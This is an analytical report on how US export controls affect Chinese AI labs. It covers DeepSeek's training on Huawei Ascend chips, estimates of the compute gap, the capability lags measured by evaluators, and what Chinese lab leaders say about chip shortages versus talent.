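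*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, gives the best account of what moving to Ascend involves. The team trained the finished V4-Pro further on operations research problems, such as scheduling and transport planning, using Ascend 910C chips in Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system. With publicly available software, the chips used only 11.67% of their peak capacity for useful calculation. After the team reorganised the work and rewrote kernels, they used 34.22%.

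This is an unusually direct measurement of how much engineering can substitute for chips. The Shenzhen government said that what was probably the same project used a cluster of 1,000 chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). If output grows in proportion to the number of chips, the rewritten software let those 1,000 chips produce as much as about 2,900 running the original software. But a lab can make most of this gain only once, and a lab that uses Nvidia chips starts with better software.

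The team also found that methods developed on Nvidia chips did not transfer directly to Huawei's. Communication took 52% of the Huawei chips' running time. Sending tokens to experts, the main bottleneck on the H800, accounted for only 8% of the total because Huawei's system has fast links between chips. Most of the delay came from other exchanges, including those required by tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek had avoided when it trained V3.

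Sparse attention was also a problem, taking about a quarter of the time the chips spent on work other than communication, more than the main multiplications. The tokens it selects are scattered through memory, so the chips spent most of that time fetching data while their calculating units were largely idle. As a result, sparse attention saved less time than the number of operations it removed would suggest.

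*SLAI T-Rex* covers only post-training, the later and usually smaller stages of training. Pre-training took 96% of the chip-hours for DeepSeek's V3. Feng reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (June 2026) that Chinese chips were succeeding at running models but struggling with training. Unnamed industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) say DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips. A successful run would be much stronger evidence than anything published so far about DeepSeek's models on Huawei hardware.

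Serving users on Ascend is further along. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of six of its software packages. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the work as an exchange, because DeepSeek can't buy the compute it needs and Huawei has no leading lab of its own to show what its chips can do. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027.

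In December DeepSeek also published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) gives the company's figures for two hours on 1 December. Users sent an average of 98,000 tokens per request, and half of the requests got the first token of an answer within 277 milliseconds. The figures show that a Chinese lab is running a current model for real customers on Chinese chips, but DeepSeek chose the period, and the figures do not show how many Nvidia chips would have done the same work.

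None of these accounts gives the number of engineers involved or the time they took, so the salary cost of the move to Huawei can't be calculated from them. But the move takes skilled people away from other research, which labs with unrestricted access to Nvidia chips can avoid.

### Whether the controls caused the innovations

People on both sides of the policy debate sometimes say that the export controls led to DeepSeek's methods. To help assess that claim, the table shows what each technique does and where it came from.

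| Technique | Limit it eased | Earlier work it built on | Value on unrestricted chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Total calculation | Google's GShard and related models | High |
| Compressed attention cache | Memory | Google's methods for sharing keys and values | High |
| 8-bit training | Calculation, memory and links | Nvidia's Transformer Engine software | High |
| Guessing a further token | Speed of answers | Research at Meta | High |
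| DualPipe | Slow links | ZeroBubble, a schedule from Singapore | Moderate |
| Limit of four machines per token | Slow links | DeepSeek's own V2 | Low |

Zhao and colleagues explicitly connect the techniques in the last two rows, and the decision to avoid tensor parallelism, to the H800's links. This is good evidence that the controls shaped these design choices. They are also the least useful elsewhere, and DeepSeek dropped the four-machine limit in V4.

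The other techniques save money on any chip. Google worked on mixture-of-experts models even though it had plenty of its own chips, and Nvidia supported 8-bit training for all its customers. DeepSeek would have had commercial reasons to use both even if it could have bought H100s. Scarcity may have made its engineers look harder for savings, but with more chips they could have run more experiments and might have found the same methods sooner.

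### Who can use the published methods

The table also shows how much Chinese labs draw on openly published foreign research. Among more recent models, V4, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next all use Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues in the United States introduced in 2024, or a variant of it. Alibaba adapted the fixed-size memory in its Qwen model from Gated DeltaNet, developed by researchers at MIT and Nvidia. Chinese labs also borrow from each other, so one lab's discovery can save compute across the whole Chinese industry. Alibaba, for example, based its sparse attention on DeepSeek's and then reduced the compute its indexer needs.

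American labs can read the same reports and use much of the same code, so most of these techniques do not clearly meet Epoch AI's condition for narrowing the gap. Some help more on better hardware. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could generate text if communication between chips were the only limit. The maximum was 67 tokens a second with the network cards in DeepSeek's machines, and about 1,200 with Nvidia's GB200 system, whose chips the controls keep from China. These are theoretical limits that DeepSeek did not test, but they show how an American lab could benefit more from V3 than DeepSeek does.

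### Larger models despite the savings

Chinese labs have used their efficiency gains to build larger models. If better methods could replace chips, one would expect the labs to have held their compute steady instead. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about three times as much training compute as V3, even though it used every efficiency technique DeepSeek had developed in between. On its Kimi website, Moonshot presents K3 as part of a "sustained push at the scaling frontier".

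DeepSeek would have used more chips for V3 if it could. It designed a network that could connect 16,384 of them, but Zhao and colleagues write that it installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". The shortage also affects customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not offer K3 as a cheap substitute for American models. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot still had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time because it did not have enough compute to meet demand.

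## Measured gaps in computing power and model capability

Moonshot's compute shortage is part of a national one. Rhodium Group estimates that American AI compute is about six times what Chinese firms can use. In most recent tests, the best Chinese models do about as well as American models released four to eight months earlier, which seems a short lag for a sixfold gap in compute. Skilled researchers may explain this, but so may rented and smuggled chips, or training on the outputs of American models.

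### Estimates of the compute gap

Estimates vary widely, mostly because they count different things. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. The Institute for Progress in Washington estimates how much new compute each country would obtain during 2026. With no American exports and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much as China. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a weaker version of its B300, the ratio would fall below 4. If other American chip companies could sell comparable products too, China might obtain slightly more than the United States.

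Yearly additions vary much more than the installed total because chips from earlier years stay in use. This is one reason Rhodium Group's ratio is so much lower than 31.

The gaps between individual companies are larger than the national gap. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, cites an estimate that one leading American lab has the equivalent of 1.8 million B300 chips, at least 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek.

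### Scenarios for 2027 and 2030

Rhodium Group modelled two policies in December 2026. Under strict enforcement, the United States blocks smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. Under a transactional policy, it also closes the unregulated channels but lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers. The table gives the ratio of American to Chinese compute.

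| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip output | 2030, strong Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12, up from 6 | 17 | 5 |
| Transactional | 7, the peak | 5 | 3 |

By 2030, the ratio depends about as much on Chinese chip production as on American policy. Strict enforcement more than triples it, to 17, if China's chipmakers struggle, but raises it only from 3 to 5 if they do well. Jensen Huang argues that tighter controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. If he is right, strict enforcement makes strong Chinese output more likely and a ratio of 17 less likely. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two policies is most likely.

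The ratio also depends on how fast the United States adds computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes export controls as half of a strategy to widen the gap, with American industrial policy and foreign partnerships as the other half. Some of any increase in the ratio would therefore have happened without the controls.

### Chinese chip output

Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its chips are weaker. David Feith of the Hudson Institute says Nvidia's leading chips perform five to eight times as well as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He cites IFP's estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000–160,000 B300 chips in 2026, or 1–2% of the US total of 6.89 million.

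The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) made more generous assumptions and still found a widening gap. It assumed Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. As a percentage of Nvidia's, Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5% to 4% and then 2%, because Nvidia's output would grow faster.

Memory may limit Huawei as much as chip factories do. Each Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity*. In 2026, Changxin Memory Technologies is shipping a type of this memory that South Korea's SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024. Futurum considers this a lag of one product cycle, which suggests that Chinese output could improve considerably by 2030.

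### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. American labs have held the top score since 2023. Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, in data through December 2025. A newer Epoch AI comparison covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Since January 2026, open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months.

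Government testers get similar results. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the June model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put the lag on hacking tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. UK AISI's later test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, concluded that the gap had broadly held.

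| Tester and subject | Chinese model | US equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general | Best at each date since 2023 | Best at each date | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, general | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Not named | About 8 months |
| CAISI, general | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
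| UK AISI, hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 months |

These lags measure the time between public releases, so they exclude any time a lab has a model but hasn't released it. UK AISI notes, for instance, that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

In July some analysts thought the gap had almost disappeared. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had cut it to "a matter of weeks" (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). K3 matched or came close to the best American models on the benchmarks their developers usually report, but Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, noticed a brittleness that made him suspect Moonshot had tuned the model to those benchmarks.

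Results on hacking tasks support his suspicion. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 known flaws in browser software, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code, while the best American models did so on about 20. K3 was much further behind on these tests than on familiar ones, where it trailed by weeks.

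Chinese models have since lost ground on a prominent leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Huxiu reports that the top ten models on 8 December were all American. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. That gap of 18 points was up from 4 in January. Part of the increase comes from a new version of the test, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and long agent tasks. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could reach nine months.

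### How a 3% gap can be a seven-month lag

Other publications express the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound negligible. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) reports that the index put the American lead at 2.7% in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. *China narrowing AI gap with US*, from the state newspaper China Daily (2026), put it at 3% in October.

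Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 had 150. The five-point gap is only 3.3%, but it equals just over four months of progress at the average pace, since the best score rises by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The actual lag was longer because the best score rises in jumps. OpenAI's o3, the first American model to beat K2 Thinking's score, had come out almost seven months earlier. K2 Thinking's score also has a margin of error of about two points either way, which equals nearly two months of average progress.

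Easy tests also make differences between models look smaller. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. On tasks that the weaker of two models solves half the time, a model 400 points better succeeds 91% of the time, a gap of 41 percentage points. On tasks that the weaker model solves 99% of the time, the better one reaches 99.9%, a gap of less than one point.

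GLM-5.2's results follow this pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 91.4% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI's result deserves more weight because labs cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen.

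In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that even a lag in months can mean two things. The figures above are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, and it is longer than the backward-looking lag if the leader has sped up. Suppose the follower is now where the leader was six months ago, and the leader has gained 12 points since then. The backward-looking lag is six months, but a follower improving by 14 points a year will need about ten months to reach the leader's current level.

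### Turning a compute ratio into months

To compare the compute gap with the capability lag, one can ask how long ago American labs had as little compute as Chinese labs have now. In Epoch AI's data, the largest training runs grew from about 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 5.0 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a compute ratio of R is worth:

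12 × ln(R) / ln(4) months

A ratio of 6 corresponds to a lag of 15.5 months, and a ratio of 12 to 21.5 months. If training compute grew fivefold a year instead, a ratio of 6 would correspond to about 13 months, and if it grew threefold, almost 20. All of these are well above the observed lag of four to eight months.

However, this calculation overstates the expected lag. An American model from 15 months ago was trained with less compute and older methods. A Chinese lab that trains today with a sixth of the compute, but with methods as good as current American ones, should produce a better model than that. A fair estimate of the lag should therefore use the combined growth of compute and algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of efficiency gains ranging from threefold to tenfold a year. Multiplied by fourfold growth in compute, these give total growth of 12-fold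 to 40-fold a year.

| Compute ratio | Lag if only compute grows | Lag if methods also improve and both sides have them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5 months | 4–5 months |
| 6 | 15.5 months | 6–9 months |
| 12 | 21.5 months | 8–12 months |
| 17 | 24.5 months | 9–14 months |
| 36 | 31 months | 12–17 months |

At a ratio of 6, the expected lag is six to nine months, which is close to what testers observe. On this reading, Chinese researchers could account for the national figures by keeping up with the best methods, without being more inventive than American researchers. They could discover, read about or copy these methods, but keeping up still takes a capable staff.

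### From national totals to one training run

National compute totals are a rough guide to how much any one lab can use for a model. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. If three American labs split six units of compute equally and 12 Chinese labs split one unit equally, each American lab would have 24 times as much as each Chinese lab. Actual shares are far from equal, and both countries use many chips for other things, such as recommending videos.

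A lab can also keep its released models closer to the frontier by using a larger share of its compute for final training runs, as MiniMax and Z.ai seem to have done. This leaves less compute for experiments that would have improved its next models.

Figures for single training runs avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10^24 training operations for Kimi K2 Thinking and, more speculatively, 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, a ratio of almost 16. If both labs' methods were equally good, that ratio would imply a lag of nine to 13 months, but the actual lag was nearly seven. To make up the difference, Moonshot would have needed to get two to four times as much out of each operation as OpenAI did. This difference in efficiency is the part of the gap that most needs explaining, although an error in the GPT-5 estimate could make it smaller or larger.

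More extreme comparisons are less informative. DeepSeek's R1 scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the training compute. But Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 was inefficient for its size, and that training models to reason, as DeepSeek did with R1, raised efficiency much more than most innovations.

### What besides talent could shorten the lag

Distillation could account for all of that twofold to fourfold difference if Epoch AI's guess of a severalfold saving is right. It might also explain why K3 did well on common benchmarks and badly at hacking, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. American companies put safeguards on their public models that block many hacking requests, so K3 would have had fewer such answers to learn from. Moonshot's later K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 on three newer hacking tests, is a further-trained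 version of K3 rather than a new model, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. It is unknown whether the gain in hacking came from Moonshot's own training methods or from better access to other models' outputs.

Foreign chips that Chinese firms rent, smuggle or import under licence probably provide a large part of their compute. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2027, Chinese firms have a seventh of the American total under the transactional policy and a twelfth under strict enforcement. If the American total is the same in both, Chinese firms have about two-fifths less compute under strict enforcement than under the transactional policy. The scenarios do not separate smuggling from the other two sources.

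Some evidence concerns chip rental alone. EconoTimes, in coverage linked from its article *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), reports that American limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027 and stretch the interval between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or more. If those forecasts are right, rented chips have been important to at least two of the leading labs, and the lags measured in 2026 partly reflect chip rental that the November rule restricts.

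Stockpiled chips, such as DeepSeek's H800s, mattered more at first than they do now. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, chips that could support a frontier training run in late 2023 can supply only 1/64 of the compute needed for one in late 2026. Old chips remain useful for experiments and serving users.

Chinese chips have so far contributed little to the total. Chinese firms' installed base is about 17% the size of the American one, while Huawei's 2026 production is equivalent to only 1–2% of American production. Even under CFR's deliberately high assumptions, it is 4% of Nvidia's.

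Open publication is the hardest to measure, because it helps determine whether both sides have equally good methods. In the conversion above, at a ratio of 6, equal methods cut the expected lag from 15.5 months to between six and nine. Published research must account for some of that reduction, since Chinese models use many techniques from American and other foreign papers. But talent also accounts for some of it, because a lab needs people who can judge which papers are right and make the techniques work at scale.

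### Comparisons that would isolate talent

No two labs have the same compute, published research and access to stronger models' outputs but different staff, so the closest available comparison is between models trained with similar amounts of compute at about the same time. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model of July 2025 took an estimated 4.8 × 10^24 operations and scored 145.3 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released 11 days later, took 4.9 × 10^24 and scored 139.6. The difference is equivalent to almost five months of frontier progress. It should not all be credited to Alibaba's researchers, because OpenAI designed gpt-oss to be small and cheap to run, and the figures do not measure how much each model learned from a stronger one.

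Qwen3 scored six points higher than DeepSeek's R1 six months later, with only about a fifth more training compute. Chinese labs therefore appear to have been advancing at nearly the pace of the frontier without much larger training runs. Better methods and data must explain most of that progress, but they could have come from Chinese research, foreign research or distillation.

Comparing Chinese labs with American companies that also trail the leading models would help show how much of the Chinese lag comes from chips. EconoTimes reports that Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Amazon can buy as many American chips as it can afford, so a lag of about six months is not by itself a sign of a chip shortage.

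The November 2026 rule on remote access may provide the best test so far. Chinese labs that rent many chips abroad will lose much more compute than those that use chips in China, while both groups keep their staff. If the first group falls behind the second after the grace period ends in February 2027, the size of the drop will show how far the same researchers can make up for lost compute. The leading American companies are also making distillation harder, which would distort the comparison if the two groups depend on distillation to different degrees.

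### Serving users at scale

A lab trains a model once but needs computing power every day to serve it to customers. Processing a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so DeepSeek-V3 can process about 44 trillion tokens with as many operations as its pre-training took. A million customers whose agents each process a million tokens a day would reach that total in about six weeks. Reusing stored text reduces the number of operations needed, but chips calculate less efficiently when generating text than when training.

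Good researchers can reduce the compute needed per token, as DeepSeek's have, but demand may grow faster than they can make those savings. A lab that runs short of compute during training can accept a smaller model or a later release, but one that runs short while serving customers has to slow the service, raise prices or turn people away, as Moonshot did after releasing K3.

Prices are consistent with such a shortage but do not prove one. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for K2.6, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). K3 has almost three times as many weights, which accounts for some of the increase. On Artificial Analysis's tests in July, K3 cost about as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost four cents. Huxiu reports that by December, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01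 and scored 57.

Releasing a model's weights gets around part of the problem, because any company with suitable chips can then run it. American cloud providers can serve K3.1 Pro on chips that Moonshot is not allowed to import. Epoch AI noted in April that several of the most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, although OpenRouter's customers are not typical of AI users. But Moonshot earns less when customers use another host, which leaves it less to spend on chips and researchers for its next model.

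## What Chinese labs say and do about chips and staff

Most people who run Chinese labs say they run short of chips before researchers. Their accounts are useful because they know which runs short first, while benchmarks and compute totals can't separate the effect of chips from the effect of researchers. The labs' spending mostly fits what their leaders say, although their hiring suggests that they also need a few more experienced research leaders.

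### Liang Wenfeng on chips and young graduates

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave long interviews to the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2023 and 2024, before his company was well known abroad. According to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, he said in the second interview that DeepSeek's problem had never been money "but the export control on advanced chips". DeepSeek had started with a stockpile of 10,000 A100s and needed more to compete with OpenAI and Meta.

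Liang had little to gain from exaggerating. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of the 2024 interview, notes that the company was not raising capital, so he had no outside investors to prepare for bad news. An interview in the Chinese business press was also unlikely to change American rules.

In the same interview, he also estimated that the best Chinese teams needed four times the compute of the best foreign ones. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the compute they needed, and learning less from their data doubled it again. If he was right, Chinese labs were short of chips in mid-2024 partly because their methods were inefficient.

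DeepSeek's staff were mainly recent graduates and doctoral students, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. ChinaTalk credits Liang with getting more out of young domestic researchers than rival labs that had spent heavily on returnees. Fortune (2025) reports that DeepSeek paid about as well as ByteDance, so he wasn't hiring them to save money. Liang's interviews also advertised DeepSeek to potential recruits, which gave him a reason to praise local graduates.

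By 2026 Liang was raising money, and he told investors at a meeting that the shortage of AI talent was "only a phase", according to a transcript published by The Low Down. He argued that new industries always start short of people but train enough within two or three years. Here he did have a motive, because investors prefer to hear that staff will be easy to find. He was also talking about the whole industry, including businesses that only use AI, and far fewer people can train a leading model than can work at those businesses.

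### The January 2026 warnings

At a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), several of China's best-known AI researchers warned that the country would not catch up soon. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translated part of the summit.

Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, spoke most directly about chips. He said the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much compute, and that American labs used much of theirs to research the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers. He gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years and called even that "highly optimistic", according to OODA Loop's *China AI has 'less than 20%' chance to exceed US*. His ratio is well above Rhodium Group's sixfold estimate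 for the two countries, but in line with the gaps between individual companies.

Lin also told a story that weakens the premise that chip controls do not affect the supply of researchers. In 2023 his team lacked the resources to run every experiment on a model with 7 billion weights, so it used a smaller one with 1.8 billion. A junior colleague persuaded him to publish the smaller model because many master's and doctoral students had too little compute to experiment on the larger one. A chip shortage can therefore leave students with less practice, even though no chip rule applies to them. Students in other countries also struggle to get compute, so the controls are only part of the reason for the students' lack of it.

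Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening. Chinese labs publish their best models and American companies mostly keep theirs closed, so he thinks comparisons among open models make China look stronger than it is. In later tests, China's lag on hacking tasks shortened, but its gap on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard grew.

Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, listed chipmaking machines and software among China's bottlenecks but thought people mattered more. He said China has many strong researchers, who can reproduce almost any proven method within months, but too few of them will work on something that might fail, such as models that keep learning after training. He blamed this on the economy, the business environment and culture.

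If Yao is right, training more graduates won't solve the problem. But the shortage of risk-takers may come partly from the shortage of chips. A lab with little compute left after serving its customers has good reason to spend it on methods that others have shown to work.

Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports one analyst's suggestion that the speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200. The timing fits, since Trump had offered the chip in December and Beijing had not yet approved imports. Lobbying would explain an exaggerated account of the chip shortage, but it would not explain why Yao put more weight on attitudes to risk. Tang was speaking against his own interest, because Zhipu had listed its shares only days earlier and new shareholders do not want to hear that the company is falling behind. Calling the controls useless would also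 have been a better way to persuade Washington to relax them.

### Forecasts of delay after the remote-access rule

Predictions about the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad are more specific. Unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas compute.

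Suppose each new Moonshot model is four months behind the American frontier in capability at release, and falls another month behind every month until the next one comes out.

| Time between releases | Lag on release day | Average lag | Lag just before the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| 12 months | 4 months | 10 months | 16 months |

The average lag grows by only three months. It would grow by more if the lost compute also made each new model weaker.

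Moonshot's forecast is for the worst case, because the rule still allows smaller rentals. Unnamed insiders may also want to win Beijing's help or lower investors' expectations.

The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, has more than one cause. One of the people cited by The Business Times blamed it partly on better American safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could delay the model further. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights.

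Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors much the same on an earnings call on 18 November. He said that the restrictions would affect training and that the company's next model might take longer, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Tencent had been releasing a major version of its Hunyuan model about every two months, according to *小微日活3000万* by the columnist 卫夕指北 (2026). Lau's statement is better evidence than an anonymous forecast, because executives who mislead shareholders risk legal trouble. However, he could also have been using the restrictions to excuse a delay that had other causes.

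Lau and his colleague James Mitchell were much less worried about serving users. They said Chinese chips could already run Tencent's efficient models well, and Lau expected Chinese companies to eventually rely on domestic chips for everything. Alibaba plans to train its next model on Chinese chips, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). If it succeeds, the rule will have set Alibaba back less than the November forecasts imply.

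Moonshot's conduct supports its claim to be short of chips. In early November it was reportedly looking to rent Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia after the United States announced the rule.

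*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a contract obtained by Bloomberg for 32 servers with banned chips, but Moonshot disputes the documents. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with banned chips and the outputs of American models, and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Both men had an interest in the answer, because an administration that defends the controls would rather credit smuggled chips than Chinese engineers, and Nvidia wants to sell to China.

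### Spending on chips and on staff

The Indonesian deal suggests how much a lab will pay for compute. In late November a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour, so $150 million would have rented about 2,400 of them for a year. The same money would pay 750 to 1,500 junior researchers for a year at the salaries Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek.

Tencent favours capital spending over staff even more strongly. In the third quarter of 2026 its capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), more than six times the figure a year earlier, while spending on its 119,398 employees rose 0.6% to 32.6 billion yuan. Tencent went from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash in June to 13.7 billion yuan of net debt in September, mainly because it prepaid for compute. It is now withdrawing from some of the prepaid contracts because of the American rule.

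A Chinese company that needs engineers can raise its offer until it gets them, but it can't legally bring a Blackwell chip into China at any price without an American licence. Heavy spending on compute doesn't prove that chips are the scarcer input, because American labs with free access to chips also spend more on compute than on pay.

Tencent's payroll shows little sign of a general staff shortage. Headcount rose by 3.8%, while the average cost per employee fell by about 3%. 卫夕指北 suspects that expensive AI hires are hiding a larger fall in everyone else's pay. The accounts don't show whether this is true, since a 2025 count found only 992 AI researchers at Tencent, under 1% of its workforce.

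Labs pay to keep their researchers. In a letter to staff that Chinese media published at the end of 2025, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that average incentive pay would double in 2026 and that the company would buy back more of its employees' share options. Unvested options discourage employees from leaving, and buybacks let them turn options into cash while the company is still private. Yang also said that Moonshot's new funding would go towards many more chips.

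Such offers show that good researchers are scarce for any one lab, but they are weaker evidence of a shortage across China. When ByteDance hires an engineer from Moonshot, Moonshot loses an engineer but the total number in China doesn't change.

### Travel limits and senior hires

Beijing treats some researchers as hard to replace. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might give away secrets or that the United States might detain them. The press soon reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

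These travel limits suggest that the government worries more about losing particular people and what they know than about the total number of engineers. The limits also make researchers miss conferences and informal contact with foreign colleagues. A Chinese scientist in California may also hesitate to go home if she might not be allowed to leave again.

Chinese labs show a similar concern with a few individuals when they hire from American labs. ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, in early 2025 to lead basic research on its models, and Tencent hired Yao from OpenAI later that year. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of such moves. Both companies could choose from thousands of Chinese graduates, so they presumably wanted experience that few people in China had.

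### Yang Zhilin, Yao Shunyu and the leaders who stayed

Yang studied computer science at Tsinghua, where he worked in Tang Jie's research group, and then earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2019 he was a lead author of two well-known papers on language models, written with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Google. One of them, *Transformer-XL*, introduced a way for a model to carry information from one stretch of text to the next, so it could use much longer passages.

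Yang returned to Beijing and founded Moonshot in 2023. The company's first chatbot, Kimi, attracted attention for handling very long documents, the problem he had worked on in Pittsburgh. At the January 2026 summit he still named long context as one of Moonshot's two technical priorities, so his American training seems to have influenced the company's products as well as its leadership.

Tang had taught Yang before Yang left, and he also benefited from Yang's return. Tang earned his doctorate at Tsinghua in 2006, stayed there to teach, and founded Zhipu in 2019 to develop the university's research. After Yang came back, he contributed to GLM, the model family that Zhipu still sells, and the 2021 paper that introduced it lists both men as authors.

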